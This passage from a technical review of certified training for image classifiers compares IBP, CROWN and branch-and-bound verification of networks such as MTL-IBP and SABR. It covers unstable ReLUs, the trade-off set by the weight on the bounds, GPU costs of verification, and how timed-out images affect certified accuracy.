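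A ReLU that is active over its whole input interval passes the interval on unchanged, and one that is inactive over the whole interval outputs only zero. When intervals are tiny, nearly all ReLUs are stable in one of these two ways, so the average radius is multiplied by the fraction of ReLUs that are active. When intervals are huge, nearly all of them contain zero, which makes the ReLUs unstable, and each ReLU roughly halves the radius.

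Trained networks tend to have more inactive ReLUs than active ones, so the centres of their input intervals are skewed towards negative values. Müller and colleagues proved that, with this skew, the average output radius grows more than proportionally with the input radius. For example, a ReLU whose input interval has centre −1 and radius 1.5 outputs values from 0 to 0.5, an interval of radius 0.25. Doubling the input radius to 3 gives outputs from 0 to 2, which quadruples the output radius to 1.

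Interval widths grow faster than the size of the input box, so training on a small box reduces the penalty more than proportionally. The same effect makes the trained network harder to verify, because the verifier has to cover the full ball, where the intervals are disproportionately wide.

### What CROWN recovers and what needs splitting

Some of IBP's error occurs even when every ReLU is stable. On the box from 0.46 to 0.54, both ReLUs in the example are stable and the margin is exactly 0.1 throughout. IBP's lower bound on the margin is still 0.08 too low, because it combines the lowest value of A with the highest value of B. CROWN works backwards to write the margin as a formula in x. The two x terms cancel, so it returns exactly 0.1.

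Unstable ReLUs cause a different error. CROWN must replace each one with straight lines, and in general only splitting completely removes the resulting looseness. These two errors explain the results on the MTL-IBP network. CROWN can prove robustness where IBP fails mainly because IBP ignores cancellation. Branch and bound can also prove robustness where these lines leave CROWN's bound just below zero.

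To measure how much cancellation IBP misses, Mao and colleagues used propagation tightness, a quantity from earlier work on IBP training. It is the radius of the exact output range divided by the radius that IBP computes, when the network is treated as locally linear. For two linear layers, this amounts to comparing |W₂W₁| with |W₂||W₁|. The two are equal only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign. A tightness near 1 therefore severely restricts the weights, which helps explain why IBP training lowers standard accuracy so much.

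At a radius of 2/255, the CTBench networks with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy under MN-BaB, and the best had a tightness close to zero. The best networks at this radius therefore rely heavily on the cancellation that IBP cannot account for. At 8/255, tightness was much higher overall, and its relationship to certified accuracy was unclear.

### Unstable ReLUs in the CTBench networks

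Mao and colleagues also estimated how many ReLUs are unstable by running the network on 50 random points in each ball and counting the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive. This count is a lower bound, since a ReLU may switch at a point outside the sample. IBP gives an upper bound, because its intervals may include values that the network never produces.

The table combines these estimates with certified accuracy for the same training methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. All figures are percentages. CROWN-IBP is a verifier that uses IBP inside the network and CROWN for the output. The name also refers to a training method based on those bounds.

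| Training | ReLUs that switched | Unstable under IBP | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

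The methods rank in opposite orders under IBP and MN-BaB. The last three are within a point of each other under MN-BaB, so their order there means little, but the reversal is far too large to be noise. Anyone who compared these networks using IBP alone would conclude that MTL-IBP had failed.

CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, so the small percentages that IBP leaves unstable amount to about 2,900 ReLUs in the IBP-trained network and about 7,900 in the MTL-IBP network. More than half of those 7,900 never switched in the samples. Some of these may switch elsewhere in the ball, but tighter bounds can prove many of the others stable without splitting. De Palma and colleagues' verifier therefore runs α-CROWN on the ReLUs that IBP leaves unstable before it splits any.

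The number of unstable ReLUs explains only part of the gap. CROWN-IBP and TAPS training leave almost the same share of ReLUs unstable under IBP, but IBP certifies 49.92% of images on the CROWN-IBP network and only 28.22% on the TAPS network. The gap also depends on the width of the intervals and the amount of cancellation.

Mixed-loss networks are still much easier to verify than adversarially trained ones. On MNIST at radius 0.1, every certified-training method left far fewer unstable ReLUs than adversarial training did. IBP training left about a third as many as EDAC, a strong adversarial method, did.

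### The gap on other datasets and in retrained networks

De Palma and colleagues also ran all three verifiers on their MTL-IBP networks for other datasets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, and ImageNet64 has 1,000 classes at the same size. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The CROWN/IBP column uses the better of the two bounds.

| Dataset | Radius | IBP | CROWN/IBP | Branch and bound |
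|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 34.64 | 34.64 | 35.44 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.11 | 23.65 | 26.09 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 1.41 | 10.87 | 12.13 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.67 | 97.17 | 98.38 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.45 | 92.45 | 93.62 |

On CIFAR-10, branch and bound improves on the bounds that take less compute by 11.9 points at 2/255 and only 0.8 at 8/255. The results for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP are similar. At 2/255, IBP certifies nothing on either network, and branch and bound improves on CROWN/IBP by 11.4 points for CC-IBP and 13.8 for Exp-IBP.

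A network on which IBP fails may still need little splitting. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, IBP certifies almost nothing, but CROWN/IBP already certifies about 90% of the images that branch and bound can. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certifies 81% of them. Kaulen and colleagues also identify this as the benchmark where complete verifiers improve most on incomplete ones.

Kaulen and colleagues also retrained several networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN. Their SABR network for 2/255 reached 46.29%, while the originally published network reached 62.84% under a complete verifier. The 16.6-point difference reflects both the retraining and the change of verifier.

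The retrained MTL-IBP network suggests how much retraining matters, because the original has a published result with bounds that take little compute. The retrained network reached 50.09% with CROWN, 1.3 points below the original. If retraining affected SABR by a similar amount, nearly all of SABR's gap comes from the verifier. Mao and colleagues' SABR results support this, since the same network reached 44.79% with CROWN-IBP and 63.61% with MN-BaB. At 8/255, the retrained SABR network reached 34.47% with CROWN, less than a point below the published 35.13% from complete verification.

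### Why the radius matters

Tuning leads to very different losses at the two CIFAR-10 radii. Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to find the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP settings they list have α between 0.001 and 0.002 at 2/255 and between 0.216 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's λ was also smaller at 2/255, ranging from 0.012 to 0.029, than at 8/255, where it ranged from 0.305 to 0.5. The search limited α to between 0.001 and 0.5, and the chosen values reach both limits, so more extreme settings might work as well or better.

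De Palma and colleagues suggest that a larger α helps at larger radii because branch and bound is less effective there. Moving from 2/255 to 8/255 makes the ball four times as wide along every pixel. In a fixed network, the intervals become much wider, more ReLUs become unstable, and branch and bound soon has too many cases to finish. Good verification results at 8/255 therefore depend on training that makes the bounds tight. At 2/255, the search can make up for much looser bounds, so training can restrict the network less, which allows higher accuracy. The MTL-IBP networks had standard accuracies of 80.11% at 2/255 and 53.35% at 8/255.

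Attacks during MTL-IBP training contributed much more to certified accuracy at the small perturbation radius than at the large one. De Palma and colleagues tested this by replacing the attacked image in the loss with the unaltered one. Certified accuracy fell from 63.24% to 36.09% at 2/255, even though they had raised α to 0.01 to make verification easier, and from 35.44% to 33.62% at 8/255.

Whether a radius is large depends on the dataset. The MNIST radius of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, but MNIST images are simple, and the MTL-IBP network classifies 99.25% of unaltered digits correctly. IBP alone certifies 96.67% of the digits at that radius.

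### Varying α under different verifiers

De Palma and colleagues tested the effect of α by training CNN7 networks with many α values, using MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP at both CIFAR-10 radii. They measured each network's standard accuracy, adversarial accuracy, and certified accuracy under IBP, CROWN/IBP and branch and bound on the first 1,000 test images.

Standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose. Certified accuracy under IBP generally rose, except with MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Under the stronger verifiers, certified accuracy in some settings first rose and then fell. Judged by both standard and branch-and-bound accuracy, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP all did best at 8/255 with α around 0.5. At 2/255, CC-IBP did best with α around 0.01, and Exp-IBP worked well only in a narrow range around 0.1.

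The best α therefore depends on the verifier used to check the trained network. De Palma and colleagues argue that α should be just large enough for that verifier to succeed, because increasing it further lowers standard accuracy. A less precise verifier requires a larger α, so someone who can run only IBP should put a heavy weight on the bounds and accept a less accurate network, while someone with a branch-and-bound verifier can use a much smaller weight.

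De Palma and colleagues also found that the training losses with the best results under branch and bound were lower than the verified loss, whether the verified loss was computed with IBP or with the better of CROWN and IBP. The best networks for a complete verifier therefore came from losses that do not require fast bounds to succeed.

α is not the only setting that controls this trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with 20 values of α between 0.000001 and 1, keeping De Palma and colleagues' other settings fixed, and compared the networks using CROWN. At 2/255, some networks from their wider search were better than any of these. The search also varied the attack radius, the training radius and the length of each training phase, all of which can change how much the bounds influence the result.

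### The two ends of the range

When α is very small, even a complete verifier certifies fewer inputs. When Mao and colleagues reduced the weight on the bounds at 2/255, both standard and certified accuracy improved at first. Beyond a certain point, standard accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell sharply. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, reducing SABR's λ from 0.01 to 0.003 raised standard accuracy from 79.69% to 81.48% but lowered certified accuracy under branch and bound from 63.33% to 60.01%. At α = 0 only adversarial training remains, and certified accuracy drops to about zero. Complete verifiers are therefore most useful in a middle range of α, where the bounds are too loose for IBP but still tight enough for the search to finish.

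With α = 1, MTL-IBP becomes IBP training, and a complete verifier adds little. On CTBench's IBP-trained network, the certified accuracy from MN-BaB is about 0.1 percentage points below adversarial accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could hardly improve on it. However, IBP training gives much lower standard accuracy than mixed training.

Networks described as IBP-trained are not always at this end of the range. Kaulen and colleagues included the loss on unaltered images (the clean loss) in their IBP training and let the search choose its weight. They define its final weight as a fraction of its starting weight, which gives final weights of about 0.89, 0.51 and 0.18 for the three IBP settings they list for 2/255. As the weight falls, standard accuracy drops from 75.26% to 71.40% and then 69.18%, while certified accuracy under α,β-CROWN rises from 54.29% to 55.54% and then 55.99%. This loss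 contains no attack, but it is unsound for the same reason as MTL-IBP's. The clean loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, so a weighted average that includes it may fall below the worst case.

Older results suggest that a clean loss also increases the benefit of a stronger verifier. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 networks finished training with equal weights on the clean and verified losses, and an exact solver improved their result at 2/255 by 5.9 points over IBP alone. CTBench's IBP-trained network, which had no clean loss after the first epoch, gained only 1.8 points when MN-BaB replaced IBP as the verifier. The comparison is loose because the architectures and verifiers differ, but it fits the steady progression among the six CTBench methods. The same change of verifier adds 7.2 points for CROWN-IBP training, 33.1 for TAPS, 51.5 for SABR and over 63 for STAPS and MTL-IBP. Networks therefore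 depend on a stronger verifier to different degrees, and an unsound loss does not by itself determine how strong that verifier must be.

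## What verification costs in time and hardware

Kaulen and colleagues give the fullest account of the time and hardware that verification needs. They trained hundreds of CNN7 networks, selected those with the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN on them with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds per input. Each run had one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, 14 processor cores and 220 GB of main memory. They kept the verifier's default settings so that tuning would not favour one training method. They consider careful tuning crucial to the verifier's performance, however, so a tuned verifier might have needed less time.

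### Seconds per input and hours per network

The table gives the mean time per input for each training method. The published totals and means imply how many networks each mean covers, and the hours per network are calculated assuming 10,000 test images. The last column gives the time spent searching for good training settings.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Seconds per input | Networks | GPU-hours per network | Search hours |
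|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 47.35 | 10 | 132 | 237 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 52.03 | 11 | 145 | 227 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 27.11 | 10 | 75 | 318 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 7.39 | 11 | 21 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 11.73 | 12 | 33 | 340 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 15.54 | 12 | 43 | 297 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 9.10 | 8 | 25 | 457 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 13.69 | 13 | 38 | 159 |
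| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.43 | 2 | 104 | 1,577 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 45.68 | 7 | 127 | 1,495 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 15.12 | 5 | 42 | 1,568 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 16.32 | 9 | 45 | 758 |

Verifying one MTL-IBP network at 2/255 takes 47.35 seconds per image, so 10,000 images take about 132 GPU-hours, or five and a half days on one GPU. Because the images are independent, four GPUs could finish in about 33 hours. The 110 networks in the table needed about 7,200 GPU-hours in total, or 300 days on one GPU.

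Each mean covers networks with different accuracies, so the table compares the training methods only roughly. At 2/255, though, the gap between IBP and the mixed losses is too wide for these differences to matter much. A SABR network took seven times as long to verify as an IBP network.

### Verification compared with training

Training one of these networks takes far less time than verifying it, but the exact ratio is uncertain. Kaulen and colleagues ran each search with three random seeds and 100 trials per seed. Each trial trained one network and evaluated it with incomplete verifiers. They do not state whether the 236.68 search hours for MTL-IBP at 2/255 cover one seed or all three. The verification totals beside that figure cover every selected network, which suggests that the search hours cover all 300 trials. However, RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN*, the library used for the experiments,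 has an example search for this setting with 100 trials and a single seed. The example has no running time to compare with the 236.68 hours.

With 300 trials, each takes about 0.8 hours, and verifying one network takes about 167 times as long. With 100 trials, each takes about 2.4 hours, and the ratio is about 56. Each trial includes time for incomplete verification, so the ratios to training time alone would be slightly higher.

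The ratio is much lower in the other two settings. At 8/255, verification for MTL-IBP takes 10 to 29 times as long as a trial. On TinyImageNet, where training is slower, it takes 7 to 20 times as long. The whole TinyImageNet search for MTL-IBP took 1,577 hours, while verifying the two networks selected from it took 208 hours.

The IBP-R experiments from 2022 allow an independent check. De Palma and colleagues trained a network for 2/255 in about 9,340 seconds on an Nvidia Titan V, an older GPU. They then timed verification on the correctly classified images among the first 500 test images. The published timeout percentages imply that there were 386 of these, which took 113.42 seconds each on average. Verifying them took about 12 hours, nearly five times as long as training. At the same rate, verifying the full test set would take about 94 times as long as training, which is between the two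 estimates for MTL-IBP.

### Why the small radius costs most on CIFAR-10

Kaulen and colleagues attribute the heavy computation needed at 2/255 to the large gains from complete verification in that setting. In the other settings, less is left for the search to resolve.

Many images are also ruled out before the verifier computes any bounds, because the network misclassifies them or an attack succeeds. On the CTBench MTL-IBP networks, this happened for 32% of images at 2/255 and 64% at 8/255. These cases usually finish quickly and lower the mean time.

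Verification can still be slow at a large radius. De Palma and colleagues timed three branching rules on two IBP-R networks, one for each radius, and found that the 8/255 network took longer to verify. UPB is their own rule, FSB was the leading rule at the time, and SR is an older one. The time limit was 1,800 seconds per image, and the subproblem counts exclude images on which UPB or FSB timed out.

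| Radius | Branching rule | Mean seconds | Mean subproblems | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | UPB | 113.42 | 931 | 5.70 |
| 2/255 | FSB | 127.65 | 1,244 | 6.22 |
| 2/255 | SR | 215.89 | 5,185 | 11.66 |
| 8/255 | UPB | 237.24 | 936 | 12.55 |
| 8/255 | FSB | 243.29 | 795 | 12.92 |
| 8/255 | SR | 303.76 | 6,745 | 15.13 |

These means leave out misclassified images, which are more common at 8/255. Counting those images as zero seconds gives UPB means of about 88 seconds at 2/255 and 129 seconds at 8/255, so the larger radius still takes longer. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks for 8/255 took so little time to verify largely because they were trained with up to half the weight on a verified loss, which IBP-R does not have.

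This also helps explain why IBP networks are not the fastest to verify at 8/255. Their mean time rose from 7.39 to 13.69 seconds between the two radii, while that of MTL-IBP networks fell by three quarters. Kaulen and colleagues do not discuss this reversal, but their training settings may explain it. Their IBP loss includes a clean loss, and in the three IBP networks whose settings they list for 8/255, the bounds end up with about 28%, 50% and 54% of the weight, compared with 22% to 50% for MTL-IBP. The two methods therefore put similar weight on the bounds at this radius, so there is little reason to expect IBP networks to be easier to verify. At 2/255, the bounds had far more weight in the IBP networks than in the MTL-IBP ones.

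The choice of networks may also have raised IBP's mean verification time at 8/255. One of the 13 had a standard accuracy of 62.20% and a certified accuracy of only 28.33%. None of the MTL-IBP or SABR networks listed for that radius had a standard accuracy above 59.12%. Networks with higher standard accuracy tend to have looser bounds and take longer to verify.

TinyImageNet appears faster to verify than CIFAR-10 at 2/255 mainly because its networks misclassify more images. The MTL-IBP networks classified about 40% of unaltered images correctly on TinyImageNet and about 80% on CIFAR-10. If misclassified images take almost no time, correctly classified images averaged about 94 seconds on TinyImageNet and 59 seconds on CIFAR-10.

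One result does not fit the pattern. On MNIST at radius 0.3, two MTL-IBP networks averaged 55.02 seconds per input, more than any mean in the first table, even though the cutoff was only 300 seconds. SABR networks with similar accuracy averaged 4.79 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### What determines the running time

For one input and one rival class, a rough model of the time spent in branch and bound is

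time ≈ (N / B) × t

where N is the number of cases that the verifier has to bound, B is the number it can bound at once, and t is the time for one such batch.

The number of subproblems, N, depends on how loose the first bound is and how well the verifier chooses its splits. On the 2/255 IBP-R network, the splitting rule SR needed more than five times as many subproblems as UPB. A rule that chooses better splits can also take longer to apply. At 8/255, FSB needed fewer subproblems than UPB but took more time on average.

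Multi-neuron constraints reduce the number of subproblems but increase the time each one takes. On ResNet6-A, Ferrari and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds per image for simple bounds without splitting ReLUs, and 13.2 seconds after adding the constraints. With splitting, the constraints reduced the mean time from 247.1 to 212.8 seconds. On some hard properties, the version with neither the constraints nor the new branching rule took up to 33 times as long as the version with both.

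Verification also takes more computation when there are more rival classes, and their number rises from nine on CIFAR-10 to 199 on TinyImageNet. The computation rarely grows in proportion, because most rivals score so far below the correct class that the first bound rules them out, and only the rest need a search.

The batch size B depends on GPU memory because the verifier has to store bounds and slopes for the neurons in every case it processes in parallel. Kaulen and colleagues set B as high as their hardware allowed, which was 1,024 for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on TinyImageNet. If no case closes early, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 cases, which fit in one batch on CIFAR-10 but would need 64 on TinyImageNet. CNN7 has about four times as many ReLUs on TinyImageNet because the images have four times as many pixels. That alone doesn't explain a batch size 64 times smaller, so the larger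 number of classes may also use up memory.

A verifier can also run out of memory on a large network. Ferrari and colleagues found no settings that let OVAL or β-CROWN fit in memory on ConvSuper, one of their MNIST networks. To save memory in MN-BaB, they made all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes and multipliers when bounding values inside the network. The bounds are still valid, but they may be looser than with a separate set for each neuron.

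### Most inputs finish quickly

The mean running time poorly predicts the time for any single input. On the MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues retrained for 2/255, an attack, a misclassification or a CROWN bound settled about 81% of the test images without any splitting. If these took almost no time, the other 19% would have to average about 250 seconds for the overall mean to be 47.35 seconds. This is only an estimate, because the 47.35-second mean comes from ten other MTL-IBP networks. The 250-second average also includes inputs that are still undecided at the cutoff.

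In Ferrari and colleagues' results, the time needed for each additional certificate rises quickly. On ResNet6-A, simple bounds took about 40 seconds in total for 100 test images. Adding multi-neuron constraints took about 142 seconds per additional certificate, and the full verifier, which also splits, took about 984 seconds for each certificate beyond those. These figures include the time spent on images that the verifier failed to certify. On the more heavily regularised ResNet6-B, going from simple bounds to the full verifier took about 410 seconds per additional certificate, compared with about 680 on ResNet6-A.

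### Evaluating a network once or certifying every input

In research papers, verification "at test time" nearly always means a one-off evaluation on a labelled test set. The 132 GPU-hours for an MTL-IBP network are for an evaluation of this kind. The network can then classify new images at its normal speed, without a verifier.

Researchers can reuse a network's verification results until its weights change, and then they have to repeat the evaluation. *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) provides 145 completely verified networks with their accuracies, so nobody needs to repeat those evaluations.

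The other meaning is certifying each new input while the network is in use. Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so finding out whether the network is robust at a new image requires running the verifier on that image.

A new image has no label, so the verifier can only check that the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball. This still protects against an attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε, because the original image lies within the ball around the altered one. A certificate therefore proves that the network gives both images the same class, though that class may be wrong. Misclassified images also take up verification time, because without labels they cannot be identified and skipped.

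Suppose a camera sends ten images a second to one of the MTL-IBP networks for 2/255, and each image takes the test-set mean of 47.35 seconds to verify. Each second of video then requires 473.5 seconds of computation, so the operator would need about 474 H100s running constantly to keep up. With one of the IBP-trained networks, the operator would need 74. Both figures are for 32 × 32 pixel images, which are far smaller than those from a real camera.

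More GPUs would clear the backlog, but each certificate would still arrive late. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 660 metres, on average, between taking an image and having its certificate. On a hard image, the verifier could run for the full 1,000 seconds (nearly 17 minutes) without producing a certificate.

A system that has to react immediately can therefore use only fast bounds. IBP is fast enough for live use, but it proves little on mixed-loss networks at 2/255, so an operator relying on it would have to accept the lower standard accuracy of an IBP-trained network. Tighter bounds without splitting may also be fast enough. Ferrari and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds per image on ResNet6-A, so four of the older GPUs they used could keep up with the camera.

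Complete verification is more practical when the answer can wait. With a single H100, the operator could check about one image in every 474 to monitor how often the network is robust on real footage. After an accident, investigators could run the verifier on the few relevant images with a much longer cutoff.

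## Timeouts and the convention of counting them as failures

When run on a test image, a complete verifier proves that the network is robust there, finds a counterexample, or reaches the time limit with the image still undecided. An image that the network misclassifies before any alteration is its own counterexample, so it should not time out.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that users of a complete verifier can settle more images by extending the time limit. Some images usually remain undecided, however, and by convention certified-training researchers count these as failures, together with refuted and misclassified images.

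### What the convention protects and what it hides

Suppose a verifier runs on 100 test images, proves 60 robust, refutes 30 and leaves 10 undecided. The network is then robust on at least 60 of the images and at most 70. Counting the undecided images as failures gives 60%, which is a valid guarantee whether or not those images are robust. Counting them as successes would give 70%, which includes 10 images that the verifier has not proved robust. Counting them as failures also means that a verifier cannot raise the result by giving up on an image.

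The same reasoning gives a bracket for any test set, with timeouts expressed as a share of all test images:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + timeouts

The upper limit holds because every image it excludes has a known counterexample. It is never higher than the adversarial accuracy under the verifier's opening attack, and it is lower if the search finds counterexamples that the attack missed. Raising the cutoff can only narrow the gap between the limits, since each newly settled image either raises the lower limit or reduces the upper one.

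*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) gives a similar interval for incomplete verifiers. It uses the term "false negative" for a robust image that a verifier fails to certify. Nobody can count these images directly, but a second verifier can reveal some of them. On one MNIST network, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, which is slow but gives tight bounds, certified 22% of images in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining images, certified 36% in 72 minutes. The network was the same both times, so at least 14% of the images were robust but had been counted as failures when the slow verifier ran alone. The upper limit for this network was 48%, so it is still unknown whether another 12% of the images are robust.

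Certified accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish images on which the network is known to fail from images the verifier left undecided. The difference matters to developers because more time or a better verifier may settle an undecided image, but neither can change the result for a refuted one, which has a known altered version that fools the network.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban show that counting timeouts as failures can also lose information when verifiers are used to explain predictions. A verified explanation lists the input features that could change a network's prediction. In their example, an algorithm checks the nine features of a small classifier one at a time. If it treats a timeout like a counterexample, the explanation contains feature 6, for which the verifier found a counterexample, and features 7 and 9, on which it timed out. Features 7 and 9 might not matter at all. If the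 algorithm instead puts timed-out features in a separate group and keeps varying them while it checks later ones, the verifier finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, and only feature 7 remains unknown.

### Six MTL-IBP networks at a 1,000-second cutoff

Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy and timeouts for six MTL-IBP networks. One of the competition's benchmarks also takes its instances from these networks. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds per image. The wide CNN7 has more filters in its convolutional layers than the standard one. All results are percentages.

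| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard | Certified | Timeouts | Certified + timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
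| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

The last column is not in the published table. It is a sum that assumes the network correctly classifies every image that timed out. If a few were misclassified, the sums would still be valid upper limits but slightly higher than necessary.

2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these runs used about 832 hours of computation without producing a proof or a counterexample. The wide CNN7 at 2/255 accounts for nearly half of the timeouts.

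At that radius, the true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard CNN7 and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear which network is more robust, even though widening lowered certified accuracy by almost six points.

The wide network has fewer known failures than the standard CNN7. It misclassifies 14.63% of the unaltered images, and the verifier shows that another 10.76% are not robust, compared with 16.46% and 10.92% for the standard CNN7. The wide network's lower certified accuracy is therefore entirely due to its timeouts.

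Its true robust accuracy could be higher if enough of the undecided images are robust. Let p be the fraction of undecided images that are robust, and suppose that it is the same for both networks. They are then equally robust when

60.28 + 14.33p = 66.04 + 6.58p

which gives p ≈ 0.74. If more than about 74% of the undecided images are robust, the wide network is the more robust one, and below that the standard CNN7 is.

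The brackets overlap in the other two settings as well. At 8/255, the overlap is less than half a point wide, from 35.49% to 35.92%, so the standard CNN7 is probably at least as robust, though the opposite is possible because of the timeouts. On TinyImageNet, the wide network's certified accuracy is only about half a point higher, and the standard CNN7 has 236 undecided images.

### What undecided images turn out to be

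There is some reason to expect p to be high. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks often expose non-robust inputs quickly, and that the harder cases are robust inputs that are difficult to verify. So an image that has withstood both an attack and 1,000 seconds of search might be more likely to be robust than not.

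The results published by Tjeng and colleagues allow a rough check. For all but one of their networks, they report the share of images on which a PGD attack succeeds and the share that the best earlier verifier had certified. The remaining images were undecided until Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on them for up to 1,200 seconds. The table shows what happened to those images for one small convolutional architecture, trained separately for each radius. The figures are percentages of all test images, calculated by subtracting the published error bounds.

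| Dataset | Radius | Undecided before | Then proved robust | Then refuted | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.44 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 7.96 | 6.82 | 1.14 | 0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 12.33 | 9.24 | 3.09 | 0 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 23.27 | 13.51 | 9.76 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.36 | 3.39 | 1.61 | 0.36 |

In every row, most of the undecided images proved to be robust. The share was about 85% at the two smallest MNIST radii, 75% at 0.3 and 58% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it was between 63% and 70%, depending on how many of the still undecided images are robust. The two CNN7 networks would be equally robust at a share of 74%, which is near the middle of the 58% to 85% range across all rows.

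These proportions may not hold for the CNN7 networks. Attacks have improved since 2017, and α,β-CROWN decides far more images than the earlier verifiers did, so the images it leaves undecided are harder. Still, the older results show that we can't assume a timed-out image would probably have been verified with a little more time, because PGD missed counterexamples for almost a tenth of all images on the network for radius 0.4.

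An image that one verifier leaves undecided may be decided by another. One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested has just 500 ReLUs and was trained using bounds from semidefinite programming. Their solver left about 16% of the 10,000 test images undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy was between 69.19% and 85.64%. An earlier verifier that used semidefinite programming had already certified 372 of the images on which the solver timed out. Combining the two sets of proofs raises the lower limit to 72.91% without any further computation.

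Troxell and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by building test cases whose answer they can prove mathematically. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same value s plus different constants, with b > c. The difference

relu(s + b) − relu(s + c)

is never negative, and the correct class's score is a positive constant plus the average of many such differences, while every other class scores zero. The network is therefore robust everywhere. A verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately may still compute a negative lower bound for each difference, and the errors add up over the pairs. When a verifier times out on such a network, the timeout is certainly a missed proof. No such certainty is available for a network trained on photographs.

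### Shortening the cutoff

A small number of images take up most of the verifier's running time, so a shorter cutoff saves a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues tested how much a shorter cutoff would change their comparison of training methods, which uses each method's Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network trained by the same method is at least as good in both standard and certified accuracy and better in one of them.

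On CIFAR-10, reducing the cutoff from 1,000 to 100 seconds largely preserved the fronts, but TinyImageNet needed a cutoff of 250 seconds. The table gives the total verification time for all selected networks.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Hours at 1,000 s | Shorter cutoff | Hours at shorter cutoff | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1,311 | 100 s | 208 | 6.3-fold |
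| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1,585 | 100 s | 227 | 7.0-fold |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 208 | 250 s | 119 | 1.7-fold |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 888 | 250 s | 445 | 2.0-fold |

Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving on CIFAR-10 as more than tenfold, but the reduction in their own figures is six- to sevenfold. This change alone cannot produce a saving of more than tenfold, because it makes a run that would have lasted 1,000 seconds ten times shorter and shortens any run that would have ended sooner by a smaller factor or not at all.

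We can also estimate from the totals how many images were still undecided after 100 seconds. The ten MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 were tested on 100,000 images in total. The shorter cutoff saved about 1,104 hours, at most 900 seconds per image, so at least 4,400 images were undecided at 100 seconds. Each of those images also used 100 seconds of the remaining 208 hours, so there were at most about 7,500 of them. Between 4.4% and 7.5% of the images therefore accounted for the 84% of verification time that the shorter cutoff saved.

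Average certified accuracy on these networks therefore fell by at most 7.5 points. The real loss must have been smaller, because with a limit of 1,000 seconds the verifier would still have timed out on some of these images and shown that the network was not robust on others.

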